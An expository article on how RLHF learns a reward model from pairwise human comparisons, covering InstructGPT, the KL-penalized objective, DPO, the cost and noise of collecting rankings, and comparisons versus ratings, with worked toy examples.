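# Learning a reward for language models from pairwise human comparisons

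## Prompts, outputs and the reward that RLHF learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its writing. A language model takes in a text, the *prompt*, and produces another text, the *output*. In RLHF, people read two or more outputs for the same prompt and pick the best one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from those picks to give any output a numerical score. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high scores.

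RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a larger training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three kinds of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is the main form of training on preferences. It is best suited to the many requests whose answers no program can check.

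### Why nobody writes the reward down

Reinforcement learning needs a *reward*, a number that measures how well each attempt went. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For an arithmetic problem, a program can compare the answer with the known solution and return 1 or 0. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and prints two chatbots' poems side by side. A reader may well prefer one but will struggle to state the rule behind the choice, let alone a rule that would also work for the next poem.

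Researchers in automatic summarization did have a formula, ROUGE, which counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. Suppose the reference reads "the council rejected the plan". The summary "the council accepted the plan" matches four of the five words but reverses the meaning, while "councillors voted it down" is accurate and matches none. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human judgments of 2,500 summaries and found that it could hardly pick out the ones people liked. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that optimizing a reward learned from human comparisons produced summaries that people judged better than those produced by optimizing ROUGE.

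People could also show the model what to do instead of writing a formula, and RLHF usually starts from a model trained on such demonstrations. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognize good behavior but can't perform it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. The gap between judging and doing is narrower for text, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

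Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward function to a small number of human judgments and used it to score the agent's attempts during training. They ruled out having a person score every attempt because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much human time. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred. Each judgment took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

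That saving makes the method practical, but for the remaining 99% or more, the agent trained on scores that no person had checked. RLHF for language models works the same way.

### Three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the version of RLHF that later work treats as standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a model trained to continue internet text, and first trained it to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. They then applied RLHF itself to produce InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

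Developers first sample several outputs for each prompt from the model and ask annotators which are better. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors compared outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. They only compared outputs for the same prompt. Most of these outputs came from the model before reinforcement learning began, so the annotators saw little of the kind of text that the later training would produce.

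The developers then fit the reward model. They take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. The input is a *prompt-output pair*, which consists of a prompt and one output for it. Training adjusts the network so that the chosen output tends to get a higher number than the rejected one, using a loss function that depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The fit is far from perfect. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of annotators and held one group out, the models predicted the training groups' choices about 72% of the time and the held-out group's choices about 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with one another.

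Finally, the language model itself is trained. In this role it is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward outputs with high scores. InstructGPT's training in this phase used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, and practically every output the reward model scored was one that no annotator had read.

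The results explain why the method spread. Annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Similarly, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the reward model is a target for optimization and should not be mistaken for an accurate representation of what people value.

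### The training objective

The last step has a compact mathematical form. Developers look for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

- x is a prompt from the training collection, and y is an output that the policy produces for it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that prompt-output pair.
- π(y | x) is the probability of output y on prompt x under the policy in training.
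- π₀(y | x) is the probability of the same output under the *reference model*, normally the policy as it was when this phase began.
- β is a positive number that the developers choose.
- E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's outputs.

The first term rewards high scores. The second is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose training has made an output ten times as probable as it was. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 that output loses 0.23 points of reward. The logarithm is negative for outputs that have become less probable, but its average over the policy's own outputs is never below zero, and it equals zero only if the probabilities haven't changed. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

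Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce meaningless text that earns a high reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) shows samples from a model trained without it on a simple task, continuing stories in a given emotional tone. One high-reward continuation contains the words "easily easily easily!" among other nonsense. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety when the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

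The penalty contains no information about quality, so it discourages departures from the reference model whether they are good or bad. Among outputs that the reference model would have produced anyway, only r separates the better from the worse. A policy can also go wrong despite the penalty. Lambert describes the usual pattern of *over-optimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people would perceive levels off and then falls.

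### Methods without a separate reward model

For a fixed reward r, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible output, so computing this policy directly is infeasible for real text. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward equals β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison between two outputs for the same prompt.

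Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the reference model. The policy also serves as an implicit reward model. Many developers adopted DPO because it is simpler and takes less compute.

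DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF with, in Lambert's words, "literally the same data", so most limits of the data carry over. An output that nobody compared does not appear in the DPO loss, and its probability changes only as a side effect of training on the outputs that were compared. Those side effects can be large. Lambert reports that DPO tends to lower the probability of both outputs in a pair, the rejected one more steeply. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability of some other outputs must rise, and some researchers suspect that those outputs are unlike anything in the training data.

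### Two prompts, six outputs

In a toy example that shows the gaps, one user asks how much ibuprofen an adult may take in a day, and another asks for a short poem for a grandmother's eightieth birthday. The model has produced three outputs for each prompt.

| Prompt | Output | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine dose | M1 | Gives the correct daily limit and says who should ask a doctor first |
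| Medicine dose | M2 | Gives no figure and advises asking a pharmacist |
| Medicine dose | M3 | Gives, in clear and confident prose, a limit ten times too high |
| Birthday poem | P1 | Warm, rhymed and conventional |
| Birthday poem | P2 | Unrhymed, with jokes about her age |
| Birthday poem | P3 | Two plain lines, correct and forgettable |

A typical dataset would hold one comparison per prompt. Suppose one annotator chose M1 over M2, another chose P1 over P2, and nobody saw M3 or P3.

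Six outputs make fifteen pairs, and the dataset covers two of them. Four of the missing pairs compare outputs for the same prompt, such as M2 and M3. An annotator could easily have judged these but was not asked to. The other nine each compare a dose answer with a poem. The procedure does not include collecting such judgments, although a developer might care a good deal whether training does more to remove a dangerous dose or a dull poem.

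Each of the two recorded choices shows which output someone preferred, but not by how much. M1's win also does not establish that M1 is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the alternatives on the screen, and an annotator who saw M2 beside M3 would have chosen M2, even though it is evasive. Another grandchild might have picked poem P2, and the dataset would then record the opposite preference.

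The reward model returns a score for M3 all the same, because it is a function and has a value for every prompt-output pair. A little arithmetic shows how much can hang on that value. Pretend that M1, M2 and M3 are the only possible answers, that the reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that β = 1. Let the reward model score M1 at 1 and M2 at 0, in line with the annotator's choice. The exact solution then gives these policies:

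| Score for M3 | Probability of M1 | Probability of M2 | Probability of M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| 2 | 43% | 10% | 47% |

Both reward models fit the one recorded comparison equally well, but the dangerous answer nearly disappears under one and becomes the most likely output under the other.

Comparisons on other prompts might raise M3's score for naming a figure, if annotators tended to choose specific answers over evasive ones, or lower it, if they tended to reject factual errors and the network can recognize this one. A real dataset has tens of thousands of prompts, compared with two here, and a real policy can produce far more than three outputs for each, so most outputs will go unjudged whatever the annotation budget. The reward model has to score them based on what it learned from the judged ones.

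## What a full ranking would be and why it cannot be collected

If someone had ranked all three dose answers, the reward model would not have had to infer where the dangerous one belongs. Papers on RLHF often present pairwise comparisons as a substitute for full rankings like this. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), for instance, assumes a population in which everyone has a strict ranking of all the alternatives, and notes that these rankings are often too expensive to collect. But "full ranking" can mean several things, and for some of them cost is a fairly weak reason not to collect one.

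### What the list would contain

The smallest full ranking could be a ranking of all the outputs for a single prompt. In the toy example, the dose prompt would have one list (M1, then M2, then M3) and the poem prompt another, and outputs in different lists would not be ranked against each other.

A broader ranking would put every prompt-output pair in one list, so the evasive dose answer M2 would have to rank above or below the warm poem P1. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats this as the relevant list because the reward function must be able to score any prompt-output pair.

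Either list could record one person's preferences, or each member of a population could have a separate copy. Voting theory often assumes separate copies, with each voter ranking every candidate. Dai and Fleisig point out that in RLHF, each annotator sees a small subset of the outputs, and only a few annotators see each output.

Even complete ballots may not produce a group ranking. Suppose three grandchildren rank the birthday poems P1-P2-P3, P2-P3-P1 and P3-P1-P2. Two of the three prefer P1 to P2, two prefer P2 to P3, and two prefer P3 to P1. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also mentions this limitation of single-number rewards.

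### Too many outputs to read

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and an output is 100 tokens long, each prompt has 50,000^100 possible outputs, or about 10^470. If eight billion people had each read one output per second since the Big Bang, they would have read fewer than 10^28.

That number is somewhat misleading, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many continuations a model is realistically likely to produce. Their *branching factor* is the effective number of plausible next tokens, so a model with a branching factor of B effectively has about B^N plausible outputs of N tokens. In their tests on Llama models, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant reduced the branching factor two-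 to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output.

If the effective number of choices per token stayed at 1.2 for all 100 tokens, the model would effectively choose among about 83 million outputs. That is roughly 10^8, down from 10^470, but ranking that many texts would still take about two billion comparisons for one prompt. Only very short or very predictable outputs would leave few enough texts to rank.

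The effective count also leaves out some of the outputs that matter most, because Yang and colleagues cut off the least likely tokens at each step of sampling. Reinforcement learning can make a rare output common. Under the exact solution in the previous section with β = 0.1, a score 1.4 points above all the others raises an output from one in a million to more than half of everything the model writes. A mistaken score for a text that the model almost never produces can therefore do a lot of damage.

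### The price of ordering a sample

A developer could settle for ranking only the outputs the model has produced. With six outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, about as many prompts as InstructGPT's annotators worked on, there would be 198,000 outputs to rank.

A counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of comparisons a full ranking needs. Three outputs have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons have at most four patterns of results, too few to distinguish six orders. In general, n outputs have n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) and k comparisons have at most 2^k patterns of results. Any method that always finds the right order therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For six outputs, log₂(720) is about 9.5, so the minimum is ten, and there is a method that never needs more than ten.

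The method can skip at least five of the fifteen pairs because preferences in a ranking are transitive. If M1 beats M2 and M2 beats M3, then M1 ranks above M3 without a direct comparison.

| What the annotators rank | Minimum number of comparisons | All possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Six outputs, separately for each of 33,000 prompts | 330,000 | 495,000 |
| All 198,000 outputs in one list | 3.2 million | 19.6 billion |

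The low figures hold only if each comparison is chosen based on the earlier answers. Two outputs that end up next to each other in the ranking must be compared directly, since no third output lies between them. Nobody knows beforehand which outputs will be neighbors, so a schedule fixed in advance must include every pair to guarantee the full ranking.

For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues paid crowd workers $720 for 2,000 comparisons, or 36 cents each. At that rate, the separate rankings would cost about $119,000 and the single list about $1.2 million. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000 and describes developers spending millions. Experts cost more than crowd workers, but a large company could afford the separate rankings and perhaps the single list.

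Cost does rule out collecting personal rankings. Having 1,000 people each rank the six outputs for every prompt would cost about $119 million. Each person would have to make 330,000 comparisons, which would take almost three years of full-time work at one minute per comparison.

### People give inconsistent answers

The figures so far assume that people never make a mistake or change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between chatbot answers to their own questions, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons, which is a large inconsistency, though from a small sample. If every judgment had the same independent chance of being wrong, 68% agreement would correspond to an error rate of about 20%.

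Asking about the same pair repeatedly can correct independent errors. If 20% of answers are wrong, a developer can keep asking until one output is four wins ahead. This takes between six and seven answers on average and picks the wrong output less than 1% of the time. Ranking six outputs for each prompt would then take about 2.2 million answers instead of 330,000 and cost roughly $800,000.

For long lists there is a more economical approach than repeating every comparison. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many comparisons it takes when each answer is wrong with probability p. For large n, the number is close to

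( 1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p)) ) · n · log₂ n

where I(p) = 1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the amount of information in one unreliable answer, measured in bits. The first fraction reflects the extra answers needed to gather enough information to identify the order. The second reflects the cost of making sure that each pair of neighbors is the right way round. The multiplier is about 2.3 at an error rate of 10% and 4.4 at 20%. The single list of 198,000 outputs would need about 15 million answers, or $5.6 million at Bansal's price.

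People are least consistent about close pairs. In the memory study, they repeated 74% of their choices when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A list of 198,000 outputs contains many neighbors that readers can barely tell apart. For a pair that splits opinions 51 to 49, a developer who wants to be 99% sure of the order would have to collect answers until one output was 115 wins ahead, which takes more than 5,600 answers on average. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren and Liu, 2019) derives limits for this more realistic situation, in which some pairs are noisier than others.

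Repetition also fails if a person makes the same mistake each time. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, call these *persistent errors* and consider them natural when all the answers come from one human. Gu and Xu cite a proof that when answers are sometimes wrong, asking about every pair only once cannot reliably recover the exact order. Real preference datasets are close to this case because they typically hold a single comparison for any two outputs (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*). Asking several people avoids repeating the question to one person, but it mixes error with real disagreement. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time, and how much of their disagreement came from error is unknown.

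An approximate ranking is much easier to collect than the exact one discussed above, and it may be good enough, because swapping two outputs that people can hardly tell apart does little harm. Gu and Xu mention an algorithm that works with one question per pair when fewer than one answer in sixteen is wrong. With high probability, it puts every item close to its true place, with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. Human answers are wrong more often than that, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

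### Training keeps producing new outputs

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), following Dai and Fleisig, notes that the model in RLHF changes while the data is being collected, unlike the candidates in an election. Developers want comparisons between outputs of the current model or a closely related one, because different models write differently. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and data that a team can't use promptly often becomes outdated. Lambert also reports that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

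A finished ranking can take in a few new outputs cheaply. A seventh output for a prompt needs at most three comparisons to find its place among the other six, and a new entry in the list of 198,000 needs at most 18 if the answers are free of errors. The trouble is the volume. If training sampled another hundred outputs for each of the 33,000 prompts, updating the separate rankings would take at least 18 million comparisons, and people would have to make them while the training was running. (An AI judge could keep up, at the price of replacing the human judgments.)

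Retraining a model does not change which of two texts is better, and a ranking of every possible output would already include anything the new model wrote. Such a ranking would therefore not go out of date after retraining. Developers' actual rankings do go out of date because there are too many possible outputs to rank, so they can only rank samples.

### Is a good poem better than a good dose recommendation?

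People can often compare outputs written for different prompts, which suggests that a single list for all prompts is meaningful. Bansal and colleagues showed annotators two prompts, each with one output, and asked which output answered its own prompt better. When both outputs had won their earlier same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still picked a winner in 71% of cases and declared a tie in the rest. For summaries of Reddit posts, two annotators agreed 62% of the time, compared with 69% when the outputs shared a prompt. For general requests to an assistant, they agreed 69% of the time across prompts and 70% within the same prompt.

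A user's dog was scratching a lot, and the model suggested that it had dry skin and needed a good bath. Another user wanted chili recipes, and the model replied that it had no experience in cooking. Each reply had lost to a better alternative. When the annotator compared these two replies with each other, they preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

So people can make such comparisons about as consistently as ordinary ones, at least when the requests are similar in kind. Bansal and colleagues expect people to have trouble comparing, for example, a recipe for fried rice with instructions for stealing a neighbor's wifi, where the first prompt calls for help and the second arguably for a refusal.

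Their question is also ambiguous, because "better" can mean better of its kind or more important to get right, and the two meanings produce different lists. P1 may be nearly perfect as a birthday poem and M1 merely adequate as medical advice, yet most people would sooner do without the poem. Dai and Fleisig assume that all prompt-output pairs are comparable. Whitfill and Slocum give the question a definite meaning by asking about preferences between whole models, which matters when training has to trade one prompt against another. A developer who wants a single list has to decide first what it is for, but needing that definition doesn't make the list impossible to collect.

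### What if outputs differ in only a few ways?

The counting argument treats outputs as unrelated items, so any order is possible. Real outputs share features, and Jamieson and Nowak showed how much this can reduce the number of comparisons needed. They assume that each item has a known position in d-dimensional space, and that a person has an ideal point in the same space and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it.

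Imagine a reader ranking six poems that differ only in length, preferring those closer to an ideal length. Between a poem of 40 words and one of 80, the reader prefers the shorter if the ideal is below the midpoint, 60. The six poems form fifteen pairs, whose midpoints divide the scale into sixteen stretches, and every ideal length within a stretch gives the same order. Only 16 of the 720 orders are therefore possible, so four comparisons are enough to find the right one. When n outputs differ along d dimensions, the number of possible orders grows like n^(2d) instead of n!. For 198,000 outputs in ten dimensions, this reduces the theoretical minimum from 3.2 million comparisons to about 320.

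Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds items one at a time and collects only the comparisons whose answers don't already follow from earlier ones. Each answer shrinks the region that could contain the ideal point, and soon most new comparisons have only one possible answer. On average, the number of comparisons collected grows in proportion to d·log n, and in simulations with 100 items it never exceeded twice the theoretical minimum. If pairs are picked at random instead, finding the exact order takes almost all possible comparisons.

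Their test on real data, human judgments of the similarity between 100 audio signals, was less impressive. With three dimensions, an error-tolerant version of the algorithm asked about 18.5% of the pairs, and the resulting order contradicted the human judgments on 29% of pairs. The three-dimensional map they had fitted to all the judgments already contradicted 21%, so most of the error was present before the algorithm skipped any questions. Some of that error was noise in the judgments, and three dimensions may also have been too few.

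Several papers on language models assume that a small number of dimensions can describe preferences. *From Weights to Words* (2026) proposes that a few factors drive most preferences in many everyday domains, and *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts people's preferences between outputs into 21 categories. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) extracts several dimensions from ordinary comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) is closest to Jamieson and Nowak's scheme because it describes each user as a weighted mix of shared features and learns a new user's weights from a few comparisons. Many of its experiments used language models to simulate users because few datasets contain several users' judgments of the same pair.

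Even if the assumption is right, someone has to place each output in the space. Jamieson and Nowak treat these positions as already known. M1 and M3 might differ only in the dose of ibuprofen they give. Accuracy clearly matters here, but placing M3 correctly on a scale of accuracy requires knowing how much ibuprofen is safe.

### Which obstacles are decisive

There are too many possible outputs to rank them all, even if annotators were free, tireless and perfectly consistent. Rankings of samples go out of date for the same reason. Collecting complete rankings from each of many people would cost too much. Noise in people's judgments rules out an exact order for long lists, though an approximate one could still be useful.

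None of these obstacles prevents a developer from ranking half a dozen outputs for each of tens of thousands of prompts. Such a ranking would have caught M3 if M3 was in the sample. Low dimensionality would help rank an output outside the sample, but the output's position would be a prediction from its features, and that prediction can be wrong in ways that no annotator has had a chance to notice.

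## Comparisons, ratings and short rankings as questions to people

A developer who can only collect judgments on a sample of outputs must still decide what to ask about them. An annotator who sees M1, M2 and M3 could grade each one, pick a favorite or rank all three. These tasks take different amounts of effort and give different information about M3.

### Five formats

An *absolute rating* is a number for a single output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. The annotator reads only that output but has to judge it against a standard that stays the same over time. In a *pairwise comparison*, the annotator compares two outputs with each other instead of with a standard and decides which is better. A *graded comparison* also asks how large the difference is, usually with options from "slightly better" to "much better". With three or more outputs, the annotator can pick only the best one (*best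 of several*) or put all of them in order (a *short ranking*).

Suppose the annotator knows how much ibuprofen is safe. If asked only for the best of the three dose answers, the annotator picks M1, and the dataset doesn't record whether the evasive M2 is better than the dangerous M3. A short ranking would record this, as would ratings of 6, 4 and 1. The ratings also show that M3 is bad, whereas a ranking can only show that it is worse than the other two.

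The table shows how many pairs one answer puts in order and the most information it can carry. An answer with k equally likely values carries log₂ k bits.

| Format | Outputs to read | Pairs put in order | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 bits |
| Pairwise comparison without ties | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Graded comparison with eight levels | 2 | 1 | 3 bits |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 | 2 bits |
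| Ranking of four | 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits |

Real answers carry less information than the maximum. If 20% of pairwise choices are wrong, each one carries about 0.28 bits, and an annotator who gives nearly every output a 5 or a 6 supplies about one bit per rating. In theory, nine ratings can still carry 25 bits, while a ranking of the same nine outputs can carry only 18.5. The argument for comparisons therefore has to rest on how well people answer each kind of question.

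### Why researchers turned to comparisons

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to assign numbers to qualities that have no physical unit by asking people only which of two items has more of the quality. In his model, each item has a true position on a scale, and random noise affects every comparison. The more lopsided people's choices are, the further apart the two items must be. A 90–10 split implies a gap about five times as wide as a 60–40 split does.

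Christiano and colleagues gave a similar reason ninety years later. They found that people could give consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots and for new behaviors such as a backflip. People could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out.

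In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and fitted reward models either to the program's comparisons or to its exact scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the scores contained no error. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the scores varied so widely in size, which made them hard for a network to predict. On Atari games, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. So some of the early advantage of comparisons did not come from human inconsistency, and scores that varied less in size might have removed that part.

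*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the method to text. An early version asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10, which the researchers dropped for three practical reasons. Two good labelers could agree on the order of the samples but use different parts of the scale, so their ratings needed rescaling. As training changed the model's writing, labelers adjusted to the new samples and their ratings drifted. And when most ratings were 7s and 8s, a labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, such as typing 7 every time.

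The replacement was to choose the best of four outputs, which spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more outputs. Suppose a Reddit post takes a minute to read and each summary takes ten seconds. Choosing between two summaries then takes 80 seconds and gives one pairwise comparison, while choosing the best of four takes 100 seconds and gives three.

Theory only weakly supports asking people to choose among more items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyzes how quickly estimated scores approach the true ones when each answer picks the best of m items. The worst-case squared error is inversely proportional to the number of answers for any m, so a larger m can reduce it only by a constant factor. Choices also get noisier with more options, and the paper cites advice from psychology to compare no more than seven at once.

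Comparing samples wasn't easy either. Two labelers picked the same sample out of four only 38% of the time when choosing the happiest continuation of a story, and 46% of the time when choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only about 61% of the time. Every summary tended to have some flaw, so a labeler had to weigh, for example, an omission against an inaccuracy. The paper suggests asking people to describe a problem with the summary instead, because two people who disagree about which flaw is worse may still accept that both are real.

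People can also agree on the wrong thing. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that some labelers were looking for copied text as a quick check of a summary's accuracy.

### InstructGPT's short rankings

For each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had a contractor rank all the outputs shown, between four and nine of them. The contractors had written some of the prompts, and customers trying earlier versions of the model had submitted the others. The contractors had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat. The researchers told them to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear.

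The reward model learned only from the rankings the contractors made as training data, in which they put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted. For the final evaluation, the researchers instead told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team really cared about.

The contractors' agreement rate of 73% was slightly lower than the 77% of a separate group who had taken no screening test. These rates can't be compared directly with the 38% and 46% for best-of-four choices, because random choices would agree on half of all pairs but only a quarter of best-of-four choices. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement that labelers closed. InstructGPT's contractors closed 45% of it. In the best-of-four study, the labelers closed 17% for stories and 28% for summaries, and the authors closed just under 50%. The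 comparison is still rough because the tasks were different.

A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for four outputs and 36 for nine. Rankings of that size for 33,000 prompts give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model *overfitted* in a single pass, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data could train the network on the same text eight times.

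The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The model scores each of the nine outputs once. The training program then computes the 36 differences between those scores and averages the loss over the 36 pairs. This took much less computation, and the model became much better at predicting comparisons it had not trained on. Averaging also keeps a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

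The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine outputs contain much less information than 36 independent choices could. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits, roughly half of what the independent choices could carry. Anyone who knows the order of the eight pairs of neighbors can work out the other 28. One mistake can also create many false pairs. If an annotator ranks a confident answer with a dangerous dose, like M3, as the best of nine when it is the worst, all eight pairs that include it are wrong.

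Rankings can also hide inconsistency. When asked about one pair at a time, a person might choose P1 over P2, P2 over P3 and P3 over P1. A ranking cannot record that cycle, so the data will look transitive even if the person's preferences are not.

### Are comparisons more reliable?

Ratings for M1 and M2 can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher, but a comparison can't be turned back into ratings. This might suggest that comparisons can never beat ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested that argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks with 100 crowd workers each. Some workers, chosen at random, entered a number for every item, and the others said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors.

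| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
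| Quality of advertising taglines* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

*These tasks have no correct answers, so the figures show how often workers disagreed.

Comparing was faster and more accurate than rating on every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, so a rating converted into a comparison is not the comparison the person would have made. Comparing helped a great deal with distances between cities but hardly at all with taglines, the task closest to judging a language model's writing.

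Comparisons can have fewer errors per answer and still be less informative than ratings, because each comparison carries at most one bit. Shah and colleagues worked out the worst-case error when people give n answers about d items. With ratings, the average squared error per item is d·σ²/n, where σ is the amount of noise in one rating. With comparisons, the error also grows with d and shrinks with n, so comparisons are more accurate if their noise is low enough. It is hard to tell from the theorem how low the noise must be, because the upper and lower limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They recommend trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known, which is possible for circles but not for birthday poems.

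For chatbot answers, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that the two formats often conflict. (Bansal also led the later study of comparisons across prompts.) Crowd workers either rated single outputs from 1 to 7 or compared two outputs, with ties allowed. For 500 pairs, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and checked them against the direct ones. The results differed 59% of the time. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI judge GPT-3.5, but its tables have these figures the other way round.)

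The conflict is milder than it looks from that number. In 45% of all cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which happens easily when about 80% of the outputs get a 5, 6 or 7. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of cases. One group of 13 people rated the outputs and another group of 13 compared them, so part of the total is ordinary disagreement between people.

The paper's own figures give an idea of how large that part is. Bansal and colleagues measured 63% agreement among the people who made comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The same rule also gives 63% agreement between ratings and comparisons. The two calculations are not quite the same, because the paper's figure compares one worker with the majority of three others. But they suggest that switching both the format and the person changes the result little more than switching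 the person alone.

Some conflicts between comparisons and ratings seem to come from which question people were asked. In one example, people who compared two outputs chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the outputs marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 outputs for every prompt. When people compared the selected outputs with a reference model's, the win rate rose from 34% without selection to 39% with the rating-trained model and 45% with the comparison-trained one. When people rated the outputs instead, the gains were 5 points with the rating-trained model and about 4 with the comparison-trained one. A developer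 who ran only the first evaluation would therefore conclude that comparison data are much better, although the second showed hardly any difference.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the same annotators rated two outputs on five-point scales and then chose one of six levels of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Their comparisons had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in their helpfulness ratings, though they had just given the ratings and may have been trying to stay consistent. When two outputs had the same rating, annotators still shared a preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

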